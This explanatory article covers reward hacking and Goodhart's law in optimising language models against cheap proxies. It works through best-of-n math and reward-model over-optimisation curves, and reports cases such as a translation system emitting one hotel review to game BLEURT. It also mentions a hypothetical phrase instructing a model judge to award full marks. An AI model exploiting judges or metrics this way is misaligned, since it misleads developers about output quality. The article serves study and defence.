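| Combination fitted to the judge | 0.87 | 0.41 |

More verdicts from the judge would only help estimate these same weights more precisely. A regression fitted to human ratings would have given word count a weight of about zero, and a few hundred such ratings would be enough to show that the combination was worse than the original proxy.

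## Why does selecting outputs by a proxy weaken its link to quality?

If a developer generates 16 summaries and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, that summary is probably better than average, but the proxy probably also overrates it. A high score can come from high quality, an error in the summary's favor, or both. The more summaries the developer chooses from, the more the proxy is likely to overrate the winner.

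This is an example of Goodhart's law, whose popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from 1975, was that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all of them can affect generated text:

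- **Regressional:** The proxy is quality plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** The proxy tracks quality over the usual range but not at extreme values. A longer summary may cover more of an article, but a 300-word summary of a two-sentence notice is a failure.
- **Causal:** The proxy and quality normally rise together, but raising the proxy does not raise quality. Careful writers may cite more sources, yet adding citations to a careless summary doesn't correct it.
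- **Adversarial:** Someone with other goals games the proxy, such as a vendor who knows that ROUGE will decide a contract.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The effect of noise in the proxy (regressional) is predictable, but a change in the proxy's link to quality at extreme values (extremal) often comes with little warning.

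### Picking the best of 16

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n outputs for the same request and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that proxy scores and quality are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. An output whose score is one standard deviation above average then has an expected quality 0.5 standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 independent normal scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in quality is

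0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88

Selecting outputs by the proxy still raises quality, and choosing from more outputs would raise it further. But if the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.5, anyone who assumes that quality rose by as many standard deviations as the proxy would overestimate the improvement twofold. The error can be larger on raw scores. If the proxy is quality plus independent noise, the same correlation means that the noise has three times the variance of quality, and the selected output's raw score rises four times as much as its quality.

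The proxy also predicts quality less well among the winners. If the developer repeats the selection for many articles, the correlation between score and quality among the winning summaries is only about 0.30, because their scores fall in a narrower range (range restriction). An increase of one standard deviation in proxy score still raises expected quality by 0.5 standard deviations, so if normally distributed noise were the only problem, harder selection would always help.

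### A judge choosing among four answers

In this example, selecting by quality itself would gain 1.77 standard deviations, so selecting by the proxy gives half of the possible gain. In general, this share equals the correlation between the proxy and quality among outputs for the same request.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a model judge in this role. The data were 5,000 prompts from the website Chatbot Arena with four answers each, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 graded every answer separately from 0 to 100. A reference score that came with the data stood in for quality, and the main result was

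recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

where each term is an average reference score. Pooled over all answers, the judge's grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27, and recovery was just 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

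The pooled figure was higher because most of the variation was between prompts (81% for the reference scores and 74% for the judge's grades), and that variation doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Ties also made choosing harder, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave the same grade to 67% of the pairs of answers it had to choose between.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts:

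| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery stays close to the within-prompt correlation, as the normal example predicts, but the rule is only approximate. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, as is usual for best-of-n, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was 2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so this gap could easily be chance.

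The choice of candidates can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, GPT-5's pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the good answers from one another.

Asking judges to compare answers directly gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs of answers, direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though 500 very easy pairs account for a little of the improvement. But in small tests of choosing among four answers, with both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini, comparing every pair recovered less than grading each answer separately and used more than twice as many tokens.

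### Measuring the pressure

Choosing among four answers puts little pressure on a proxy compared with choosing among a thousand. Researchers often measure this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more selection changes the distribution of outputs:

D = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the model writes output y, and p(y) is the probability that y is the final output after selection.

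For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. Before selection, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

D = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 to the divergence.

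Many papers treat this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n outputs are unlikely to include duplicates, as with most long texts.

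### When the highest scores are errors

Suppose that 1% of outputs have a glitch that raises their proxy score to five standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy is a model judge, the glitch might be a phrase that looks like an instruction to award full marks. The glitched outputs are of average quality, and the other 99% behave as before.

An ordinary validation test would probably not reveal the problem. The glitch lowers the correlation over all outputs only from 0.50 to 0.44, and a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no glitch at all. But in best-of-n selection, a single glitched candidate is enough to win, and the probability of having at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

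| Candidates | Divergence | Quality gain without glitches | Share of winners with the glitch | Quality gain with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 4% | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.25 | 63% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.62 | 100% | 0.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, the developer does no better than picking at random. If the glitched outputs were one standard deviation worse than average, choosing from 100 would already lower quality.

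Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern using 60,000 responses to one prompt. Their artificial proxy equalled the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. As n, the number of responses to choose from, grew, the true score of the selected response first rose and then fell. Even a proxy that is perfect for all but the top-scoring 5% of outputs can fail this way, because at n = 50 the selected response comes from that 5% in 92% of cases. In that setting, a tuned rule that favoured high scores but did not always pick the highest outperformed ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50.

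A proxy can also fail without any distinct glitch if its errors have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this case. To see the effect, suppose that a proxy is quality plus an independent error, with a variance of 1 for quality and 3 for the error. The correlation is 0.5 whatever the shape of the error distribution. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail:

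| Proxy score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

For ordinary scores, the proxy with heavy-tailed errors is at least as good as the one with normal errors. But roughly one output in a thousand scores above 10 on it, nearly always because of a huge error. With normal errors, only one output in 3.5 million scores that high, usually because it has both good quality and a favorable error.

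Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for independent errors. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of outputs above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. They also show that keeping the divergence small does not protect against heavy tails, because a model can produce outputs with very large errors rarely enough to keep the divergence close to zero, but often enough to make its average proxy score as high as desired.

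El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They too prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which applies.

Heavy tails may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two reward models gave to text written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. BLEU and cosine similarity have a maximum, so their errors cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The glitch example describes their failures better.

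Even when a proxy's errors have light tails, selection can stop improving quality if the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exactly right for outputs more than one standard deviation from average quality, and has normal errors with variance 4 for the rest. Its correlation with quality is 0.52, but the highest scores go almost entirely to outputs within one standard deviation of average, because only those have errors. The paper says that extreme selection brings expected quality back to zero, the average. The correct limit is one standard deviation above average, because selection with normal errors still favours the best of these outputs. Selection can't do better than that limit, however many candidates there are.

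### Why training finds errors that sampling misses

Strong optimisation produces rare outputs, and a proxy's correlation with quality on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of its correlation on rare ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the same explanation for why best-of-n fails at large n.

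Best-of-n can only choose from what the model already writes. If one output in a million exploits an error in the proxy, the 16 samples in best-of-16 have a 0.0016% chance of including such an output. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs, trains the model to make the high-scoring ones more probable, and repeats this with the changed model. If each round made the exploit ten times as common, it would go from one output in a million to nearly every output in six rounds.

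Training can also reach an exploit that the original model would almost never produce, if each small step towards it raises the score. If a proxy favours length, training rewards slightly longer answers at each stage, until they are far longer than any in the data used to validate the proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model against a proxy that counted citations, legal terms and words. The proxy score rose steadily while its correlation with correctness stayed near zero.

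### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

The standard measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings of so many optimised outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies and tracked the gold score.

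The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In the normal example with a correlation of 0.5, the gain in quality is close to 0.66d for n from 4 to 1,000, so α = 0.66 and β = 0. If β were 0.15 instead, quality would peak at d = 2.2, or about 340 candidates.

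Gao and colleagues attribute the loss captured by α mainly to noise, and the loss captured by β mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For both methods, β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

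Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalising divergence during training had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. The larger limitation is that the gold model is itself a proxy, so the curves don't show any gap between its scores and what people want.

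Later studies have mostly found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on another gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In some cases the gold score rose and then fell as selection became stronger, while in others any selection lowered it.

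Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to measure how the peak depends on the amount of training data, a relationship for which the 2022 study had no formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data, but for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost equally well.

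Their theory also suggests that the best divergence to aim for grows roughly with log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. By the best-of-n formula, a proxy trained on ten times as many comparisons can then be used to select from about ten times as many candidates.

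## What has happened when systems were optimised against cheap proxies?

Some systems reached record proxy scores while their outputs became nearly useless. Others improved about as much as they would have if optimised against a score that takes far more resources to produce. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether a system can score highly without writing well, and on how long the optimisation continues.

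### Unreadable summaries and repetitive captions

In 2017, Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a news summariser in three ways. One version learned to predict reference summaries word by word, another used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and a third mixed both objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary on two scales from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
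|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE score, but people rated the resulting summaries worst. Even relevance fell, although sharing more words with the reference should make a summary more relevant. The mixed version's ROUGE score rose about half as much, and people rated its summaries highest on both scales.

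ROUGE-L allows this kind of failure because it ignores whatever stands between the matching words. In the bridge example, the garbled summary "the council to close the the bridge June" contains six of the reference's eight words in the right order, so it scores 0.75, twice the score of the correct paraphrase.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues found something similar with image captions in the same year. Their first proxy, SPICE, extracts the objects, attributes and relations from a caption and checks them against those in reference captions, but it doesn't measure grammar. A model trained on SPICE alone wrote detailed captions that often repeated phrases. The researchers then trained on the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to rare n-grams. Human raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those from the same model trained to predict the references or to maximise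 the other standard metrics.

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-n selection to compare ROUGE with a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts. As n grew, the quality of the summaries ROUGE selected peaked sooner and at a much lower level than the quality of those the reward model selected. ROUGE also became a worse guide to human preferences as the summaries improved. It agreed with human raters on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs written by a model trained on human feedback.

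### One hotel review for a third of the test set

Trained metrics agree with people better than overlap scores do on many test sets, so they might seem safer to optimise. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested this on translation systems in six language directions. They first trained each system normally, then fine-tuned it with minimum risk training. For each source sentence x with reference y, the system produces 12 candidate translations ŷ, and training reduces the expected loss

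risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

where Δ is lower for translations that the chosen metric scores higher. Training therefore shifts probability towards the candidates with the best scores.

The table shows the English-to-German results at the point where the metric used in training peaked. UniTE is another trained metric, used here with only the reference, and BARTScore is the probability-based proxy. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

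| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

BLEURT is a trained metric that compares a translation with its reference. A translation system trained to score well on it learned to output the same German hotel review for many different English sentences. The review praises the location and the staff and contains a word that does not exist. The system produced it for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and produced a version that differed in one capital letter for another 386. Together, these were more than a third of the test set.

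BLEURT gave the hotel review high scores whatever the reference was, including 0.87 against "123" and 0.90 against "a". BLEURT doesn't take the source sentence as input, so it can't use the source to detect that the translation is about something else. Yan and colleagues trace the sentence to the translation data, which contain many hotel reviews, and suggest that BLEURT's own training data had the same bias. BARTScore had a similar weakness. The German-to-English system trained on it often repeated the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

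The researchers measured repetition as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the test set that received a given output. If all 3,003 outputs are different, the entropy is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, and the reference translations reach that value. The BLEURT-trained system had an entropy of 6.58, which is what a test set divided evenly among about 96 different sentences would have.

The collapse took time and did not happen in every language. BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 training steps, while BERTScore, COMET and UniTE all peaked within 600. Before the collapse, COMET and UniTE had risen along with BLEURT, although BLEU and BERTScore had already fallen. When the target language was English, training on BLEURT peaked within 550 steps and improved the other trained metrics too, so whether a metric is a useful training target can depend on the language.

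The less dramatic results in the table are harder to interpret because nobody rated these translations. Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 15%, and the researchers suggest that the system may have found equally good translations with different wording. But they also cite a 2022 study by Amrhein and Sennrich, who used COMET to choose among candidate translations and found that it was insensitive to changes in numbers and names. Training on such a metric would do little to correct errors such as "July" for "June".

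### When the same metric chooses and grades

A metric can also influence a translation system without any training. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system writes n candidate translations and outputs the one that is most similar to the others on average:

best candidate = the y that maximises (1/n) × Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

Here u is a metric such as COMET, and each of the other candidates serves as the reference in turn. The output will score well if it is then graded with the same metric.

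When translations are selected for their score on one metric, grading them with another only partly corrects the overestimate of their quality. In 2024, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag compared metric scores with human ratings and found that trained metrics overrated such translations even when a different trained metric had been used to select them. This fits the pattern of errors shared among judges and among trained metrics. People gave higher ratings to translations selected with a group of metrics than to those selected with one.

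WMT25 was a large test of the same problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic ranking that the organisers published before the human one. For most language pairs, it weighted five scores equally, three from trained metrics (CometKiwi, MetricX-24 and XCOMET) and two from judges built on GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organisers hoped that mixing methods would limit the advantage of systems tuned to any one of them. They also warned that trained metrics tend to agree with each other, and that some teams had used a similar judge as a reward.

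One such system was Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from a judge built on DeepSeek V3. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how people then rated the translations. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people rated best overall. The best automatic rank is 1, and human scores run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

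| English to | Shy, automatic | Gemini, automatic | Shy, human | Gemini, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The automatic ranking overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the system was still good. People ranked it fifth or better, allowing for ties, among about 20 entries in 12 of the 16 language pairs. It was the best of the small, openly trained systems in ten pairs. Tuning on metrics may well have improved it.

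The trained metrics account for most of the inflation in Czech and Egyptian Arabic, the two language pairs where the component scores are easiest to compare with human ratings. In both pairs, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini and both judges scored it below, although one of the differences was only 0.1 points. Averaging only the judges' scores would therefore have put Gemini ahead in both pairs, as people did. But the judges were unreliable on the Arabic. People gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100, probably because it wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, while the judges gave it about 75.

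The organisers say only that the system's training may explain the gap between the two rankings. It is not clear that tuning caused the wrong kind of Arabic, since several systems with no known metric tuning also got very low human scores there. The automatic ranking for Maasai used only chrF++, so the system's first place there does not show that the trained metrics favoured it.

Lavie and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked whether tuned systems make the metrics look worse. They recalculated each metric's agreement with people on whole systems after keeping only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services:

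| Method | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |

Removing the tuned systems narrowed the gap between COMET-22 and chrF from 0.080 to 0.016, so those systems seem to explain most of COMET-22's weak result at WMT25. Removing them hardly affected overlap scores, presumably because few developers still tune on those scores.

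The largest gain in the table was on the sentinel metric, which scores only how the translation reads. This suggests that tuned systems produce text with surface features that raise scores on metrics of this kind, regardless of the source text's content.

Removing systems also changes how much the remaining ones differ in quality, which weakens the test. Some small judges that probably nobody tuned on also changed, and one lost 0.09. But COMET-22 and most of its relatives moved in the same direction, which would be unlikely if tuning had no effect. The organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

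### BLEU as a reward for a chatbot

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as a reward for training newer chatbot models. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had been unstable and had made outputs worse. BLEU would also be expected to work badly as a chatbot reward, because most requests have many good answers and a reference shows only one.

The first test measured how often BLEU picked the same answer as a human user on 889 pairs of chatbot answers, using references written by other language models. With five references per request, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched users' choices 65.1% of the time. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports 75.6% agreement in one place and 77.6% in another.

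They then used BLEU as the reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each request, the model writes a group of eight answers, and each answer gets an advantage

Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where Rₖ is its reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The researchers trained on 5,000 requests, mostly writing tasks, for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests with a reward model of eight billion parameters, with random rewards, or by direct imitation of the references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

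| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, it did slightly better than the reward model, though simple imitation beat both. The random reward had little effect or made results worse, so the training procedure alone did not produce the gains. BLEU also scored answers up to 48 times faster than the reward model.

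These results are more convincing than a rise in BLEU would have been, because the benchmark judge was not used in training. The BLEU-trained model also scored higher than the other two on an automatic check of factual claims for two sets of questions, and tied with the reward-model version on a third. The check only counts how many claims are supported and does not measure whether they answer the question.

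The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's authors, who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. The first rated the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so if the second annotator called more than 5% of the pairs ties, they preferred the reward-model-trained answer more often than the BLEU-trained one.

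The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% and 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references used in training contain that word. BLEU is unlikely to have rewarded this, so Chang and colleagues suspect that the training procedure amplified a tendency the models already had. The models trained with the reward model showed a similar tendency to use "Sure!".

### Tuning the instructions of an airline agent

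An optimiser can also change a model's instructions without changing the model. Ryan and colleagues did this with an agent that handles airline customers in a simulation called τ-bench, which can check whether the agent completed each task. They used 25 tasks for training and another 25 for testing. They ran the agent eight times on each training task and used AutoMetrics to build a combined score from the 200 results.

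The score was a learned combination of three criteria, all judged by a language model: whether the agent followed the airline's rules, applied membership benefits correctly, and passed difficult cases to a human. This is therefore evidence about combined judge criteria rather than about a metric like BLEU, which takes little compute. An optimiser called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the score, using 2,000 runs. Another optimisation targeted the true result of each task.

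| Target of the optimisation | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| True result | 0.68 ± 0.11 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

Optimising against the learned score therefore worked at least as well as optimising against the truth. Its apparent lead of 0.04 equals one task out of 25 and is well within the uncertainty. The five trials behind each average used the same 25 test tasks, so the intervals may not reflect how much the results would change with different tasks.

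The experiment also had an advantage that most applications lack, because AutoMetrics learned its weights from the true results of the training runs, the same kind of result it was supposed to replace. A score fitted to a few dozen human opinions would be noisier. Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics built from so few tasks can pick up peculiarities of those tasks.

### What limited the damage?

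Unlike BLEURT, BLEU gives a perfect score against a single reference only to text that reproduces it, so if the reference is a good answer, the highest-scoring text is too. No single sentence can score well on every request, because it can't share many n-grams with thousands of unrelated references. The hotel review would get a BLEU score close to zero nearly every time. BLEU's use of precision also discourages padding, and its brevity penalty discourages very short answers.

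This protection depends on the quality of the references. When a very small language model wrote them, BLEU agreed with users in only 60.9% of cases, worse than picking the longer answer. The effect of reference quality on training is less clear. Chang and colleagues compared references from five language models and found a correlation of 0.34 between how well BLEU agreed with users and how good the trained model became. They call this moderately strong, but with five data points a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

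The ROUGE-trained summariser of 2017 also had good, human-written references, but these were not enough. It had learned to write only from news articles and their summaries, so it may have been able to get close to a reference only by using words likely to appear in it. The Qwen models could already write fluent answers, and the easiest way for them to raise BLEU may have been to answer the request in the expected form. Llama-3.1-8B could not reliably do this at first, so the researchers trained it on 50,000 example answers before using BLEU as a reward.

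The successful experiments also stopped early. Chang and colleagues went through their 5,000 requests once, in batches of four, for a total of 1,250 updates. GEPA changed only a prompt, which offers fewer ways to exploit a score than billions of adjustable weights. By contrast, the BLEURT experiment ran for 5,750 steps before its score peaked, and stopping earlier would have avoided the hotel reviews.

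The successes and failures differ in metric, starting model and amount of training, so it is unclear which mattered most. A useful test would be to run the BLEU experiment for ten times as long. If BLEU kept rising while the judge's scores fell, that would suggest the original run succeeded largely because it stopped early.

### Adding rewards together

Adding a second score to the reward helps if outputs that exploit the first do badly on the second. The hotel reviews did badly on BERTScore, so they are no longer a good strategy when the target is the average of BLEURT and BERTScore. When Yan and colleagues trained on such a combination, the repeated sentences disappeared, COMET and UniTE rose, and the overlap-based and embedding-based scores stayed about the same. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, and raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. That gain is slightly less impressive than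 it looks, because COMET was part of the target and UniTE uses the same underlying language model.

Yan and colleagues also tried mixing the metric with ordinary training on the references:

loss = λ × (risk) + (1 − λ) × (loss from predicting the reference)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, trained metrics improved and the other metrics held steady. As in the mixed version of the 2017 summariser, training the system to predict the references kept its output close to normal text, so the metric could only influence choices among reasonable sentences.

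Combining scores is less effective when they share a weakness, as the three trained metrics in WMT25's automatic ranking seem to have done.

In 2023, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied how far to optimise each component of a combined reward. They trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations, rewarding it for overlap with a reference reply and for matching that reply's intent. They used a separate automatic score as a stand-in for quality. As training increased each component, this score improved up to a threshold and then fell. The thresholds also depended on how the components were correlated, so measuring each threshold separately could give the wrong value.

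A fixed weighted sum cannot enforce such thresholds, because it keeps rewarding increases in a component however high it gets. The researchers instead used constrained reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights during training. When a component reaches its threshold, its weight falls, so the model earns little reward for raising it further. This improved quality by their measure, but finding the thresholds requires an independent measure of quality, which the proxy rewards were supposed to replace.

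Rewards for format and similarity can interact badly in GRPO because of its normalisation. Suppose a JSON summary earns 1 point if it parses, plus the cosine similarity of its text to the reference. Early in training, half the outputs parse and the cosines differ by only a few hundredths, so nearly all the learning is about format. Later, all eight outputs in a group parse and earn the same format reward, so subtracting the group mean removes it.

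Now suppose that four of those outputs nearly copy the reference but give the wrong month, with a cosine of 0.98, and the other four are correct paraphrases with a cosine of 0.94. The mean cosine is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the wrong summaries get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1. The difference of 0.04 hardly mattered early in training, but it now determines everything the model learns from this request. Logging the two rewards separately would show the format score at its maximum and similarity still rising, so training would appear to be going well.

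### Reward models and judges can fail in the same way

Larger scores trained on human preferences are not immune. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained small language models on preferences from several sources. At each step, the current model writes several answers, a reward model or judge picks the better one from selected pairs, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the model by minimising

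−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the current model close to the starting one. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

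The researchers then measured how often the same reward model or judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. As a separate check, they tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B when the goal was harmless answers and the pairs were chosen at random:

| Source of preferences | Win rate by its own verdicts | Change in benchmark accuracy |
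|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small reward model | 97.9% | −5.3 points |
| Beaver-7B, a safety reward model | 60.2% | 0.0 points |
| Skywork, a strong 8B reward model | 60.9% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 85.1% | +0.5 points |

The DeBERTa version had the highest win rate, but it was also the only version with a clear loss of ability. A developer who looked only at win rates would have chosen it.

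Some runs failed completely. In one, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver-7B as the reward model, and its answers to 16 sample prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps. After 500 steps all 16 were empty, though the win rate had risen above 70%. The reward model scored empty answers above many real ones, perhaps because an empty answer is harmless. In another run, a Llama model trained on DeBERTa's preferences was asked what naphthalene does and replied with a remark about Trump winning a fair election.

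These failures varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, accuracy fell by an average of 11.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16 over three runs. That spread is consistent with one collapse and two fairly normal runs, so a single successful run gives limited reassurance. The task also mattered. When the goal was helpfulness instead of harmlessness, the same Llama model reached a 96% win rate with DeBERTa and its accuracy rose by 2.2 points. On general instructions, average accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points for all three models even with the stronger Skywork model, again with huge variation, and win rates did not rise much.

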